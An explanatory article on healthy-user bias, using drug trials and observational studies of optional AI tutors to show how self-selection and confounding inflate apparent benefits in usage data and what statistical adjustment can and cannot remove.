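# Healthy-user bias in usage data: what studies of optional tutors show about measuring the benefit of AI assistants

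## What is healthy-user bias, and how does it enter a usage log?

Healthy-user bias is an error in judging whether something works. It arises when people who take up something beneficial also differ from everyone else in other ways that improve their results. The drug or product then gets credit for results its users would have achieved anyway. The name comes from medicine, which has the best-studied cases, but the bias can also occur outside medicine.

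Suppose a university offers an optional AI tutor to its 1,000 first-year statistics students. During the term 400 students use it, and they average 6 points more on the exam than the other 600. The tutor may have taught them some statistics. Or they may already have been the students who start their problem sets early, and would have finished 6 points ahead without it. Both explanations may be partly true, so the useful question is how many of the 6 points each accounts for.

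### Splitting the gap

The effect of a tool on a person is the difference between what happened to that person and what would have happened without the tool. If a student scored 71 after using the tutor and would have scored 69 without it, the effect is 2 points. But nobody sees the 69, because she sat the exam only once. Researchers have to substitute another student's score, usually that of someone who did not use the tutor. If that student was less diligent to begin with, the substitute score is too low and the tutor looks more effective than it is.

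The same holds for averages. Write Y₁ for the score a student gets with the tutor and Y₀ for the score the same student gets without it. A comparison of users with non-users sets the users' average Y₁ against the non-users' average Y₀. Subtract the users' average Y₀, add it back again, and the gap falls into two parts:

observed gap = (users' Y₁ − users' Y₀) + (users' Y₀ − non-users' Y₀)

The first bracket is the effect on users, which statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated. The second is the users' head start, the gap between users and non-users that would have existed anyway. Both brackets contain the users' Y₀, a score that nobody observed.

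Education researchers usually report such gaps in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, because points on different exams aren't comparable. If the SD on the statistics exam is 15 points, the 6-point gap is 0.40 SD. With bell-shaped scores, a gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile. Now suppose the users would have been 0.30 SD ahead without the tutor. Its effect on them is then 0.10 SD, or 1.5 points, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile. Attributing the whole gap to the tutor would overstate its effect fourfold.

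The university would also see a gap of 0.40 if the users had no head start and the tutor produced the whole difference, or if the head start was 0.50 and the tutor did harm. If struggling students are the ones who sign up, the head start is negative and the gap understates the tutor's benefit. Data on a million students instead of a thousand would make the estimate of the gap much more precise, but would not show how much of the gap came from the tutor.

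Diligence in this example is a confounder, a factor that influences both use of the tool and the outcome. It can influence use because people decide for themselves whether, when and how much to use the tool, which is called self-selection.

### Assigning the tutor by chance

A randomized trial removes the head start by taking away part of that decision. The university picks half of the students at random and offers the tutor only to them. Both halves then have about the same number of diligent students and of students with part-time jobs, and they are also similar in every trait that nobody thought to measure. Any differences between the halves at the start are due to chance, and they tend to shrink as the groups grow.

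The university can randomly assign the offer of a tutor, but it cannot make students use it. The trial therefore directly measures the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of the offer on everyone who received it, whether or not they used the tutor. If 40% of the students with an offer use the tutor and gain 0.10 SD each, while the others ignore it and gain nothing, the half with the offer will average 0.04 SD higher than the half without it. Dividing that difference by the share who used the tutor gives the effect on users, 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10 SD. This works only if the offer itself has no effect on the students who ignore it and nobody in the other half gets access to the tutor.

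The 0.04 is the more useful figure for a dean deciding whether to buy a licence for the whole year group, while a student deciding whether to use the tutor needs something closer to the 0.10.

*A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) describes a trial of vitamin A against infant deaths in 450 Indonesian villages. The distribution system failed to reach 20% of the children assigned to get the vitamin. The intention-to-treat estimate was a reduction in deaths of about 40%. Among the children who would take the vitamin if assigned to it, the estimated reduction was more than 70%. If the missed children had faced the same initial risk as the rest, the second estimate would have been only 50% (40 divided by 0.8). The higher figure implies that the missed children faced roughly three times the risk of the others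 to begin with. So the people a treatment reaches can start out much better off than the people it misses, even in a trial where failed deliveries, rather than anyone's choice, determined who was missed.

### The men who took their placebo

The classic demonstration comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a US trial that compared several drugs with a placebo in men who had survived a heart attack. One of the drugs, clofibrate, alters the fats in the blood. It made little difference to survival, with 20.0% of the men assigned to it dying within five years, against 20.9% on placebo. But among the men on clofibrate, those who took at least 80% of the prescribed dose died far less often than the others, which made it look as if the drug worked when patients took it as prescribed.

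Then the investigators ran the same comparison among the men on placebo. Curt Furberg's 2009 commentary, the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, sets out the figures, together with those of a later trial of aspirin in heart attack survivors:

| What the patients were taking | Deaths, good adherers | Deaths, poor adherers |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
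| Placebo, same trial | 15.1% | 28.2% |
| Aspirin | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Placebo, same trial | 5.1% | 22.0% |

The capsules contained no drug and could not keep men with heart disease alive, so in the formula above the effect on users was zero and the head start was the entire 13 points. After the investigators adjusted statistically for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, a gap of 9.4 points remained.

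Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalyzed the data and found that statistical correction could make good and poor adherers more comparable than people had concluded from this result for decades. The 1980 analysis had counted a missed clinic visit as zero capsules taken. Men tended to miss visits shortly before they died, so this rule put dying men in the group of poor adherers. Murray and Hernán changed the rule and also adjusted for conditions recorded at follow-up visits every four months, such as new angina or heart failure. The gap fell to 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). Their more refined analysis, *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), gave estimates between −0.7 and 4.5 points, but the intervals were wide enough to include a real gap of several points.

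In the re-analysis, part of the head start was there on the first day, and part developed during the trial as some men grew sicker and took fewer capsules. Similarly, a student might fall ill in week six and stop opening the tutor, and a questionnaire from week one would miss the illness.

*Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* (2013) mentions earlier work in which people who took their placebo faithfully did better even on outcomes that pills could hardly affect, such as motor vehicle and workplace accidents. The Catalog of Bias, in *Healthy User bias*, separates this healthy adherer effect, which concerns who keeps going, from a healthy initiator effect, which concerns who starts. It illustrates the initiator effect with a cohort of 72,527 older people, in which those who got the flu vaccine died less often than the others even before the flu season began,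 when the vaccine could not yet have been protecting them.

### The hormone therapy conflict

Hormone therapy after menopause is the other famous case, and a less clear-cut one. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) reports that observational studies, in which researchers do not decide who gets the treatment, had suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. Its report, *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), found a 29% higher rate of heart disease in the hormone group (confidence interval 2% to 63%). That is about 7 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women.

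Ray (2003), in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*, thought healthy-user bias probably explained much of the conflict. He pointed to a pooled analysis in which the better studies that took account of education and socioeconomic status found no protection against non-fatal heart disease. He also noted that the extra risk from hormones seems to fall mainly in the first year or so of use. Several large observational studies had enrolled many women who were long past that period, so they missed women who had died of heart attacks soon after starting hormones, before they could be enrolled.

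Ray shows how much this can matter with an invented example. Non-users develop serious heart disease at a rate of 4 per 1,000 a year, while hormone users have a rate of 10 in their first year and 2 after that. A four-year study that follows women from the day they start hormones finds a rate of 5.2 among users, somewhat higher than among non-users. If the study also includes 10,000 women who had already been on hormones for more than a year when it began, the users' rate drops to 2.6. The hormones then look protective, even though no woman in the example is healthier or more careful than another.

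Later re-analyses support the point about timing. When Prentice and colleagues adjusted for confounders and for the time since each woman had started hormones, the observational and randomized results for heart disease were rather similar. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, used the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational sources of the hopeful results, to compare women who had just started hormones with women who had not. The starters had a 42% higher rate of heart disease in the first two years, though the confidence interval included no difference. Over the whole follow-up, the two groups had about the same rate. Hernán and colleagues attributed the conflict between the observational and trial results largely to length of follow-up and time since menopause. Women in the trial averaged 63 years old, and *The Controversial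 History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2019) notes that many were more than ten years past menopause, whereas some observational studies included women who had started hormones near its onset.

Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, found that some studies also made a counting error by treating the time before a patient's first prescription as time on the treatment. A patient had to survive that period to be classed as a user.

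The placebo result is therefore much cleaner evidence for healthy-user bias than the hormone studies are. In the hormone studies, the bias and timing are probably both to blame, and the re-analyses do not establish how much each contributed.

### Unrepresentative samples are a different problem

The Catalog of Bias rightly distinguishes healthy-user bias from volunteer bias, which arises because people who volunteer for studies are, on average, healthier than the population. Popular accounts often confuse the two.

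Suppose the university recruits only keen students for its trial and then assigns the tutor to half of them at random. The sample is unrepresentative, but the comparison is fair because both halves are equally keen. It gives the right answer for keen students, though that answer may not apply to the rest of the year group. Now suppose a ministry collects exam results and tutor use for every student in the country. These data are fully representative, but the students chose for themselves whether to use the tutor, so the gap between users' and non-users' exam results still includes all of the users' head start.

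Economists call the head start "selection bias". Many epidemiologists keep that term for errors in who gets into a study, and *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* (2019) accordingly classes the healthy-user effect as a type of confounding. Confounding is the better description of the tutor case. The distinction matters in practice because making a sample more representative of the population does not make its users more similar to its non-users.

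### What a usage log holds

A usage log is the record a product keeps of who used it, when, how much and for what. For the statistics tutor, it would hold account names, session times, the questions students typed and the exercises they finished. Even a log with millions of lines records only what happened inside the tutor.

A usage log omits most of the confounders. It doesn't record how badly a student wanted to pass, how many hours a week she worked in a shop, or whether her flatmate explained regression to her. The lack of data on free time is a particular problem, because a student with free evenings has more time for both the tutor and the textbook, and the log records only her use of the tutor. Medical researchers who work with insurance and prescription records have the same problem. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* points out that such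 records seldom cover the healthy behaviors that distinguish patients who adhere well to treatment.

The log also omits the 600 students who never signed up. An analyst at the university could find them on the enrolment list and could also get the exam results, which the tutor's log probably lacks. An analyst at the company that makes the tutor often has neither the list nor the results. The natural substitute is to compare students in the log who used the tutor a lot with those who used it a little. Researchers call the amount of use the dose, and if students with higher doses get better grades, the tutor appears to work.

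Healthy-user bias can also affect a comparison of heavy and light users, even though all of them, unlike non-users, chose to sign up. The clofibrate comparison had the same problem, with people grouped by capsules taken instead of sessions logged. All the men in the Coronary Drug Project had agreed to join, and they had to show over two months that they would take their pills before they were admitted. Even so, among the men given a placebo, mortality differed by 13 percentage points between good and poor adherers.

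Dropout also distorts the log, in the way Ray described for hormones. The accounts still active in December belong to students who did not give up in October. Some students left because the tutor confused them or wasted their time, and a report on December's active users omits their experience. An analyst can fix this by following everyone from their first session, if the company has kept the old accounts and someone can find out how those students did in the exam. The analyst still would not know why students signed up or what else they were doing to pass.

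## What do studies of optional AI tutors find when they compare users with non-users?

Students who use an optional AI tutor usually finish the course with better results than classmates who don't. Studies at several American colleges and one German university all found this, with gaps from about 2 to nearly 15 points out of 100. All of these studies are observational, because the students chose whether to use the tutor. The studies vary a lot in which students they compare and how much they adjust for, and the size of the gap depends heavily on both.

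### An optional statistics platform at Dartmouth

Bard's *Balancing Efficacy and Engagement in Interactive Texts* gives the most detailed account. It studies Phosphor, a web platform that three sections of an introductory statistics course at Dartmouth College offered in spring 2026 as an alternative to the usual readings. The course began with 151 students and ended with 143. Phosphor was optional and ungraded, yet 90.2% of the students took at least one of its quizzes. That is high for course reading, as students estimated that the class normally did about 15% of its reading and the instructors estimated 10%.

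Phosphor has 24 lessons, each with a quiz of four questions that the software picks at random from a larger bank. Students complete a lesson by scoring at least 75% on its quiz, which they can retake as often as they like. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require a written answer, which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marks against the instructor's criteria. Each of the course's three parts also has a longer review with ten questions and a pass mark of 90%.

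Phosphor also has a chatbot, but it received only 72 queries in the whole term, and only 14 students sent more than one. Students said that general-purpose chatbots were faster and more capable, and that the lessons left them with few questions. So if Phosphor improved exam scores, it did so almost entirely through reading and marked quizzes, and we can learn very little from the results about tutoring by conversation. Given the low reading rate, many non-users probably read almost nothing, in which case even a perfectly fair comparison would measure the value of reading with quizzes against hardly reading at all.

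### Where 1.30 and 0.71 come from

Bard's main result is a predicted gap on the final exam between a student who did everything on Phosphor (24 lessons completed, 3 reviews passed) and a student who did nothing. The gap is 1.30 SD, or 0.71 SD after allowing for a midterm score. Both figures come from a regression that fits a line relating exam scores to use of the platform:

predicted score = 20.49 + 0.074 × lessons + 0.584 × reviews

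The exam had 24 points. For a student who did everything, the terms for lessons and reviews add up to

24 × 0.074 + 3 × 0.584 = 1.78 + 1.75 = 3.53 points

which is 14.7% of the marks. The SD of the exam scores was 2.72 points, and 3.53 / 2.72 = 1.30.

The students who finished everything may have been better at statistics to begin with. Bard therefore also made an adjusted comparison, which allows statistically for measured differences between users and non-users. With each student's score on the first midterm in the model, both coefficients fall:

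24 × 0.060 + 3 × 0.162 = 1.44 + 0.49 = 1.93 points

Dividing by 2.72 gives 0.71 SD, and using the second midterm instead of the first gives the same result. Comparing students with equal midterm scores removes nearly half of the original gap. Most of the drop is in the reviews' contribution, which falls from 1.75 points to 0.49. Bard calls 0.71 a conservative lower bound because Phosphor may already have raised the midterm scores, but whether it is one depends on how much of the users' head start a midterm captures.

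The coefficients are imprecise. In the unadjusted model, each is about 1.8 times its standard error, a little below the conventional threshold of 1.96. After the adjustment, the coefficient for reviews is 0.6 times its standard error. The total can be more precise than either coefficient, because students who completed more lessons presumably also passed more reviews, which makes it hard to estimate the two coefficients separately. But Bard gives no confidence interval for the total.

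Converting the gap into SDs also somewhat overstates it. On this exam, 27% of the students got full marks. Bard used a Tobit regression, which treats full marks as "24 or better" and estimates scores on a scale with no upper limit. The 3.53-point gap is on that unlimited scale, but the SD of 2.72 comes from the actual scores, which are less spread out because they stop at 24. On the unlimited scale, the SD around the fitted line is 3.17 points. Dividing by 3.17 gives a gap of 1.11 SD before the adjustment and 0.61 SD after it. The full SD on that scale would be slightly larger, so both figures would be slightly smaller.

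### Few students did everything or nothing

Only 11.2% of the class, about 16 students, completed every lesson, and 20 of the 138 students in the final-exam analysis completed none. The fitted line is therefore based mostly on students who completed some of the lessons, and the prediction for full use assumes that the twenty-fourth lesson adds as much as the first. The median student completed 11 lessons. If that student also passed one review, the adjusted coefficients predict 0.82 points more than for a student who completed no lessons and passed no reviews, or 0.30 SD by Bard's conversion.

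Bard also compared the 118 students who completed at least one lesson with the 20 who completed none. The first group scored 3.9 points out of 100 higher on the final, a gap of 0.36 SD. With so few students in the second group, chance could easily produce a gap like that (p = 0.101 on a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in users' favour). The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 10 points. Only about 14 people in the class never took a quiz or a review, so at least six of the 20 must have used the platform for one or the other.

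Bard found a larger gap for the reviews. The 31 students who passed all three scored 7.1 points (0.66 SD) higher on the final than everyone else, the only one of five planned group comparisons that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. But passing a review requires a score of 90% on material that the exam also covers, and students who already know statistics are more likely to achieve that. Lesson completions have the same problem to a lesser degree, because each requires a score of 75%. The dose in this study therefore partly measures how well students knew the material.

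### Quiz format or motivation?

Bard argues that motivation alone cannot explain the pattern, citing a change in the quizzes halfway through the course. In the first part, lesson quizzes mixed multiple-choice and written questions. Students complained that the marking of written answers was rigid and discouraging, so the lesson quizzes in the second part had only multiple-choice questions. The written questions came back in the third part.

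In the first part, each completed lesson was associated with 1.6 more points out of 100 on the midterm. Among students who had completed at least one lesson, the slope was 1.4 in the first part and −0.3, or practically flat, in the second. The completion rate rose from 49.6% to 58.8%, so students had not lost interest. If the link arose only because keen students complete more lessons and also do better in exams, it should have appeared in both parts. Bard concludes that quizzes help when students have to produce an answer themselves.

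This is a reasonable argument, but Bard concedes that the two parts differed in more than format. The first covered descriptive statistics and the second covered probability and sampling. They also fell at different times in the term, and the module reviews began at the same time as the multiple-choice quizzes, so students may have shifted effort between them.

Self-selection could produce the same pattern. A student who completes nine quizzes with written questions that her classmates find discouraging is probably able, persistent or both. Almost anyone can pass a four-question multiple-choice quiz with unlimited retries, so completing one reveals much less about the student. Completions would then predict exam scores better in the first part than in the second even if neither kind of quiz taught anything. Bard proposes randomly assigning students to quiz formats, which would show whether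 self-selection explains the pattern.

### Gaps with no adjustment

Karl Kerns and his graduate students at Iowa State University built an AI tutor for an animal anatomy and physiology lab course that enrolls 160 to 180 students a semester. *AI tutor supports student learning*, a university news article by Baxter, reports that about 40% of the students chose to use it and that their final grades averaged 4.6 percentage points higher than non-users'. Students who used it four or more times finished 9.1 points higher, about a full letter grade. The article doesn't mention any adjustment for earlier grades or other differences between the groups.

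In *How AI Tools Help Us Make Classes More Accessible, Innovative for Students*, Kerns describes the smaller gap as an "increase in their grade" for students who use the tutor, but the figures only show that these students did better than others.

The students with four or more sessions may account for most of the 4.6-point gap between all users and non-users. If they made up half of the users, the other half would have finished only 0.1 points ahead of non-users. The tutor may need several sessions to help, or the students who came back may be more persistent in general, much like the men who took their placebo.

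Baxter also mentions short surveys at the start of each class that asked students how often they used the tutor, but doesn't say whether the reported counts come from these surveys. If they do, students who skipped class had fewer chances to report use, and part of the gap would reflect attendance.

OneTutor, a startup from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), makes a tutor that uses a lecturer's course material to answer questions and set quizzes. *Beyond the Hype*, by two of its co-founders, Pretschner and Csistian, associates sustained use with a 21% reduction in failure rates in a large introductory computer science course at TUM. The figure probably comes from a talk about Pretschner's own programming course, which had about 1,200 first-semester students. The slides, *One-on-one tutoring for every student* (Pretschner, 2025), report that 34% of students failed, compared with 28%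 of users and 13% of "active users", who had at least 20 interactions.

The difference between 34% and 13% is 21 percentage points, which is 62% of the higher rate. If this is the source, "a 21% reduction" misdescribes the figure and makes it sound smaller than it is. The 34% also covers the whole class, including users. If half the class used OneTutor, the failure rate among non-users must have been 40% to bring the average to 34%. The slides report no adjustment. TUM's press release *OneTutor startup supports students with AI-powered chat and quizzes* nevertheless lists the active users' "considerably higher success rate" among the pilot's first results.

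The same slide shows no correlation between usage frequency and grades. If the tutor prevented so many failures, one would expect more use to go with better grades. Dropout might explain both results. A student who gives up on programming in November probably won't reach 20 interactions, and she will probably fail if she still sits the exam in February. The threshold of 20 would then separate students who kept going from students who stopped, and use beyond it would make little difference. Pretschner presented the findings as preliminary. *18 months of an AI tutor* (Hoffmann, 2026), an article on OneTutor's own blog, is more candid than the abstract and the press release. It concludes that the tool's acceptance is documented but its impact is still an open question.

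### Larger samples and longer lists of controls

The publisher Macmillan Learning has a much larger study of its own product, an AI tutor inside its homework platform. It recruited 36 institutions in the 2024–25 academic year, and the final analysis covers 1,231 students at 29 of them. Macmillan Learning's *How the AI Tutor Drives Student Success* sorts students by the share of homework questions on which they typed messages to the tutor, and compares each group's exam average with that of students who typed none:

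| Share of questions with typed messages | Exam gap, in percentage points | In SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24% | 3.6 | 0.23 |
| 25–49% | 5.4 | 0.34 |
| 50–74% | 5.5 | 0.35 |
| 75–100% | 1.7 (not statistically significant) | 0.11 |

The gaps in SDs are the gaps in points divided by the standard deviation of exam scores, 15.8 points. They remain after adjustment for high school grades, average homework grades, course difficulty, year in college, gender, ethnicity, eligibility for financial aid, neurodivergence and whether the student was the first in the family to go to college. High school grades are a sensible control because students earned them before they had access to the tutor. Homework grades are less straightforward because the tutor helped with some of the assignments.

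Macmillan Learning acknowledges that differences it did not measure could still explain the results, and that firmer causal claims need an experiment, but it also says in the same report that messaging "directly impacts" homework, exam and course grades. It describes students as "their own counterfactual" because each student has one score for typing messages and another for clicking ready-made prompts. This is wrong because both scores measure how a student used the tutor, not how she would have done without it.

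The homework data give a better comparison because the same students did some assignments with the tutor and some without. On assignments where the tutor was available, students who messaged it scored 5 to 8 points higher than those who didn't. Compared with assignments that had no tutor, their advantage was only 1 or 2 points. The assignments without a tutor may have been easier, which would shrink the second gap. But some of the first gap may come from evenings when students rushed through the work without opening the tutor, whereas assignments without a tutor involved no choice about using it.

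Students who typed their own messages also scored 6 to 10 points higher on exams than those who only clicked the ready-made prompts, and the publisher advises instructors to encourage typing. The advice may be good, but the two groups probably differed before they opened the tutor, because typing a question takes more effort than clicking one and is easier for students who have some idea of what they haven't understood.

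*aiPlato* (Dange, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) examines a platform that gives step-by-step feedback on physics problems, used in a course at the University of Texas at Arlington. Two of the paper's four authors list an affiliation with the company that makes the platform. Students could earn extra credit on four optional assignments, and 87 of the 114 in the course agreed to let their data be used. The 16 who attempted more than 70% of the problems averaged 85.39 on the final exam, while the 39 who attempted fewer than 30% averaged 71.53.

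The researchers adjusted for scores on an exam, homework and quizzes from before the platform was introduced, which are better controls than a midterm taken halfway through. They report a gap of 13.86 points "after adjusting for prior performance", but this is the raw gap, since 85.39 minus 71.53 is exactly 13.86. The adjustment affected the significance test, in which the three levels of use still differed (p = 0.012), but not the reported gap. Their effect size of 0.81 SD is based on almost the same difference, 13.7 points, so it is in effect unadjusted too.

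They did adjust their estimate of the odds of getting an A or a B in the course, but they had too little data to support it. Heavy users had 62 times the odds of light users, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to about 8,500, and only one of the 16 heavy users got a lower grade. As at Dartmouth, students made little use of the chat. On the one problem the paper breaks down, all 61 students who attempted it used the button that checks their work, but few opened the chat. Using aiPlato more also meant attempting more physics problems, so the gap between heavy and light users includes whatever students gained from the extra practice.

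### No gap in perceived learning

The exception to the pattern is *Ein KI-Tutor geht in die Lehre* (2026), a study of OneTutor users and non-users by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), where Pretschner is also affiliated. It covered 84 courses at ten universities in the summer of 2025. In a classroom survey of 270 students, 80% had used OneTutor. Students rated how much they had learned in the course through three statements, which the researchers averaged into an index from 1 to 4. Scores were about 3.4 whether students used the tool often, rarely or never. In a separate survey inside the tool, students who sent more messages than the median scored 3.51 and the rest scored 3.43.

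This is weak evidence that the tutor made no difference. Only about 54 of the 270 students were non-users, and more than 90% of all respondents agreed that they had learned a lot that was new, so users had little room to score higher than non-users. Lecturers distributed the survey at the end of the semester, so it will have missed many students who had dropped the course. The researchers also could not get exam results, for data protection reasons.

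Non-users also differed from users in ways that could affect learning. They reported less interest in technology (2.1 out of 4, against 2.6 for students surveyed inside the tool), and more of them found their own notes and conversations with other students helpful for the exam. Many said they learned better by looking things up and working through them. If they were good independent learners, the tutor could have helped users even if both groups scored the same.

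In *An AI Tutor Enters Academia*, the English summary of the study, Stumpf, Löwel and colleagues take the results to suggest that users made real gains and that non-users reached similar success by other methods. That may be true, but the averages would also be equal if the tutor added nothing and the two groups were alike. The press release from the institute bidt, *The AI tool OneTutor in higher education*, goes further and states that students achieve comparably good learning outcomes without AI, although the survey measured only how much students thought they had learned.

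### What the studies adjusted for

The table lists the variables behind each comparison and some important ones that are missing.

| Study | Comparison | Adjusted for | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphor, Bard | Full use against none | One midterm score | Motivation, study time, grades from before the course |
| AI Tutor, Macmillan Learning | Levels of messaging against none | High school grades, demographics, homework grades, course | Motivation, free time, help from elsewhere |
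| Iowa State, Baxter | Any use, or four or more uses, against none | Nothing reported | Earlier grades, attendance, motivation |
| OneTutor exam, Pretschner | Active users against the whole class | Nothing reported | Earlier grades, dropout, motivation |
| OneTutor survey, bidt | Frequent, infrequent and non-users | Nothing in this comparison | Exam results, earlier grades, students who had left |
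| aiPlato, Dange and colleagues | Heavy against light use | Earlier exam, homework and quizzes, in the significance test only | Motivation, time management, other practice |

None of these comparisons adjusts for how much students worked outside the tool. At Dartmouth, Bard plans to make completing the lessons count towards the course grade, expecting more use and a cleaner measure of what each lesson adds. More students would probably do the lessons, but those who still skipped them would lose marks and would probably differ from their classmates even more than the 20 students who skipped an optional platform.

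## What can adjusting for demographics and earlier grades remove, and what does it leave?

Adjusting for demographics and earlier grades removes the part of the users' head start that those variables account for. The rest stays in the result and can't be distinguished from a benefit of the tool.

### Three ways to compare like with like

Take the university from the first section again, where 400 of 1,000 students use the tutor and finish 6 points (0.40 SD) ahead of the others. Suppose the registrar knows whether each student had high or low grades at school:

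| School grades | Users | Their exam average | Non-users | Their exam average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 280 | 77 | 240 | 74 |
| Low | 120 | 67 | 360 | 64 |

Overall, users average 74 and non-users 68. But 70% of users had high grades in school, compared with 40% of non-users. Among students with similar school grades, the gap is only 3 points, so the different mix of grades accounts for half of the original 6-point gap.

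Matching pairs each user with a non-user who had the same school grades, then averages the differences within pairs. Fewer non-users than users had high grades, so some non-users appear in more than one pair. The average difference is 3 points.

Regression fits an equation to all 1,000 students at once:

predicted score = 64 + 3 × use + 10 × high grades

Here "use" and "high grades" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The 3 is the predicted score gap between a user and a non-user with equal grades. Regression can adjust for many variables, but where data are scarce, its predictions depend on the equation's assumed shape. If hardly any non-users had top grades, it would predict the scores of top-grade non-users from the scores of weaker students.

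A propensity score is the probability that someone with given characteristics uses the tool. In the example, it is 280/520, or 54%, for students with high grades and 120/480, or 25%, for the others. The score adds nothing to matching when there is only one yes-or-no variable. But almost no two students are alike on all of 15 variables, so it is much easier to compare students whose estimated scores are similar.

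An analyst can also use the scores to weight the non-users. Each non-user with high grades counts as 280/240 = 1.17 students, and each with low grades counts as 120/360 = 0.33. The weighted non-users have the same mix of grades as the users, and they average 71, again 3 points below the users' 74.

The methods agree here because the gap is the same in both rows. If the tutor helped weaker students more, matching and this kind of weighting would give the average for users, while regression would give more weight to groups with plenty of both users and non-users. All three methods also need overlap, meaning non-users who resemble the users. Wasserman, Hansen and Elliott (2025) note in *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment* that some matching techniques drop users without a close counterpart, so the result no longer describes all users.

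All three methods rest on the same assumption, which matters more than the choice of method. Among students with the same measured characteristics, use of the tutor must be unrelated to how well they would have done without it, as if a coin toss had decided who used it. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, consider this assumption, also called "selection on observables", difficult or impossible to defend in most applied work.

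Analysts often support an adjusted comparison with a table showing that, after matching, users and non-users have the same average age, grades and other characteristics. This table is useful, but it covers only measured variables. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that the data alone cannot refute the claim that omitted variables cause no bias.

If the tutor's true effect is 1.5 points (0.10 SD), as in the first section, the adjusted gap of 3 points is still twice the true effect.

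### A trait nobody measured

Diligence could account for the other 1.5 points. Suppose that for students with the same school grades,

exam score = T × use + c × diligence + everything else

where T is the tutor's effect, c is the effect of diligence, and everything else is the same on average for users and non-users. Average this over the users, do the same for the non-users, and subtract:

adjusted gap = T + c × (users' diligence − non-users' diligence)

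The second term is the bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarize it as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". If a one-SD increase in diligence raises the exam score by 0.25 SD, and users are 0.4 SD more diligent than non-users with the same grades, the bias is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 SD, or 1.5 points.

The remaining bias depends on how much users and non-users still differ after adjustment. Users might be 0.6 SD more diligent than non-users overall but only 0.4 SD more diligent than non-users with the same grades, because grades partly reflect diligence. Adjusting for grades would then remove a third of the diligence gap.

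Adjusting for demographics may remove far less of the imbalance. Suppose 60% of users and 50% of non-users are women, and women are on average 0.2 SD more diligent than men. Gender then accounts for 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 SD of the difference in diligence between users and non-users. Most of the variation in diligence is among people of the same gender, the same age or the same family income, so a long list of demographic controls can leave most of the imbalance in place.

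The biases from several unmeasured confounders add up, and they can have opposite signs, so adjusting for only one confounder can make the estimate worse. For example, students who find the course hard may be more likely to open the tutor, which makes the tutor look less effective. Suppose this contributes −0.06 SD of bias and diligence contributes +0.10 SD, for a total of +0.04 SD. If an analyst surveys students about difficulty and adjusts for their answers, but has no measure of diligence, the bias rises from 0.04 to 0.10 SD.

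### Noisy grades

Even if an analyst only needs to adjust for ability, grades measure it imperfectly. McCaffrey, Lockwood and Setodji (2011) observe in *Inverse Probability Weighting with Error Prone Covariates* that test scores are almost always the key control in studies of educational programs. Test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus luck on the day. The test's reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores, so a test with no luck in it has a reliability of 1.

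Call the users' lead in true ability A, the effect of ability on the exam b, and the grade's reliability within each group r. If ability is the only confounder, then

unadjusted gap = T + b × A

Regression subtracts the part of the gap that grades predict, which is the users' lead in grades times the slope relating grades to exam scores. Luck averages out in large groups, so the lead in grades is also A. But luck does affect the slope. Students with high grades include some who were lucky, and they do less well on the exam than their grades suggest, so the slope falls from b to b × r. Therefore

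adjusted gap = T + b × A − b × r × A = T + b × A × (1 − r)

If users are 0.5 SD higher in ability and each SD of ability raises the outcome by 0.7 SD, they have a head start of 0.35 SD. Adjusting for ability with a measure whose reliability is 0.7 removes 0.245 SD of this and leaves 0.105 SD. By comparison, Macmillan Learning reported adjusted gaps of 0.11 to 0.35 SD for its tutor.

Suppose a user and a non-user both got 70 at school. Users are abler as a group, so the user is more likely than the non-user to have got that grade on a bad day. On average she is still 0.15 SD abler (0.3 × 0.5), so adjusting for grades doesn't remove the whole difference in ability.

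The reliability that matters is the one among the students being compared, which can be well below the national figure a test publisher quotes. Suppose a test has a national reliability of 0.90, and the variance of true ability at a selective university is a quarter of what it is nationally. If luck adds as much variance to scores there as elsewhere, the reliability at the university is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.10) = 0.69.

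Matching and propensity scores do not avoid this problem. Wasserman and colleagues explain that groups balanced on noisy scores are not balanced on true achievement. *How do Propensity Score Methods Measure up* (2015) compared seven ways of using propensity scores in simulated data and found that even low levels of measurement error caused substantial bias.

Adjusting for more earlier grades removes more of the bias if the grades' errors are independent. Averaging two grades that each have a reliability of 0.70 gives a reliability of 0.82, which cuts the bias in the example from 0.105 to 0.062 SD.

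An exception arises when the noisy score itself determines who gets the program. If a university gave the tutor to everyone who scored below 60 on a placement test, luck on the test would affect who got it, and the observed score would be the right thing to adjust for. Wasserman and colleagues study a similar case, a Texas program of extra school days in which schools' measured results influence the decision to take part. But students choosing an optional tutor can also consider what they know about themselves, which their grades only partly reflect.

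### Diligence that changes during the term

Even a perfectly reliable school grade would not reflect anything that changed after it was given. A student who made little effort at school may decide in September to take her degree seriously, and start using both the tutor and the textbook. Adjusting for school grades would compare her with students who are still making little effort.

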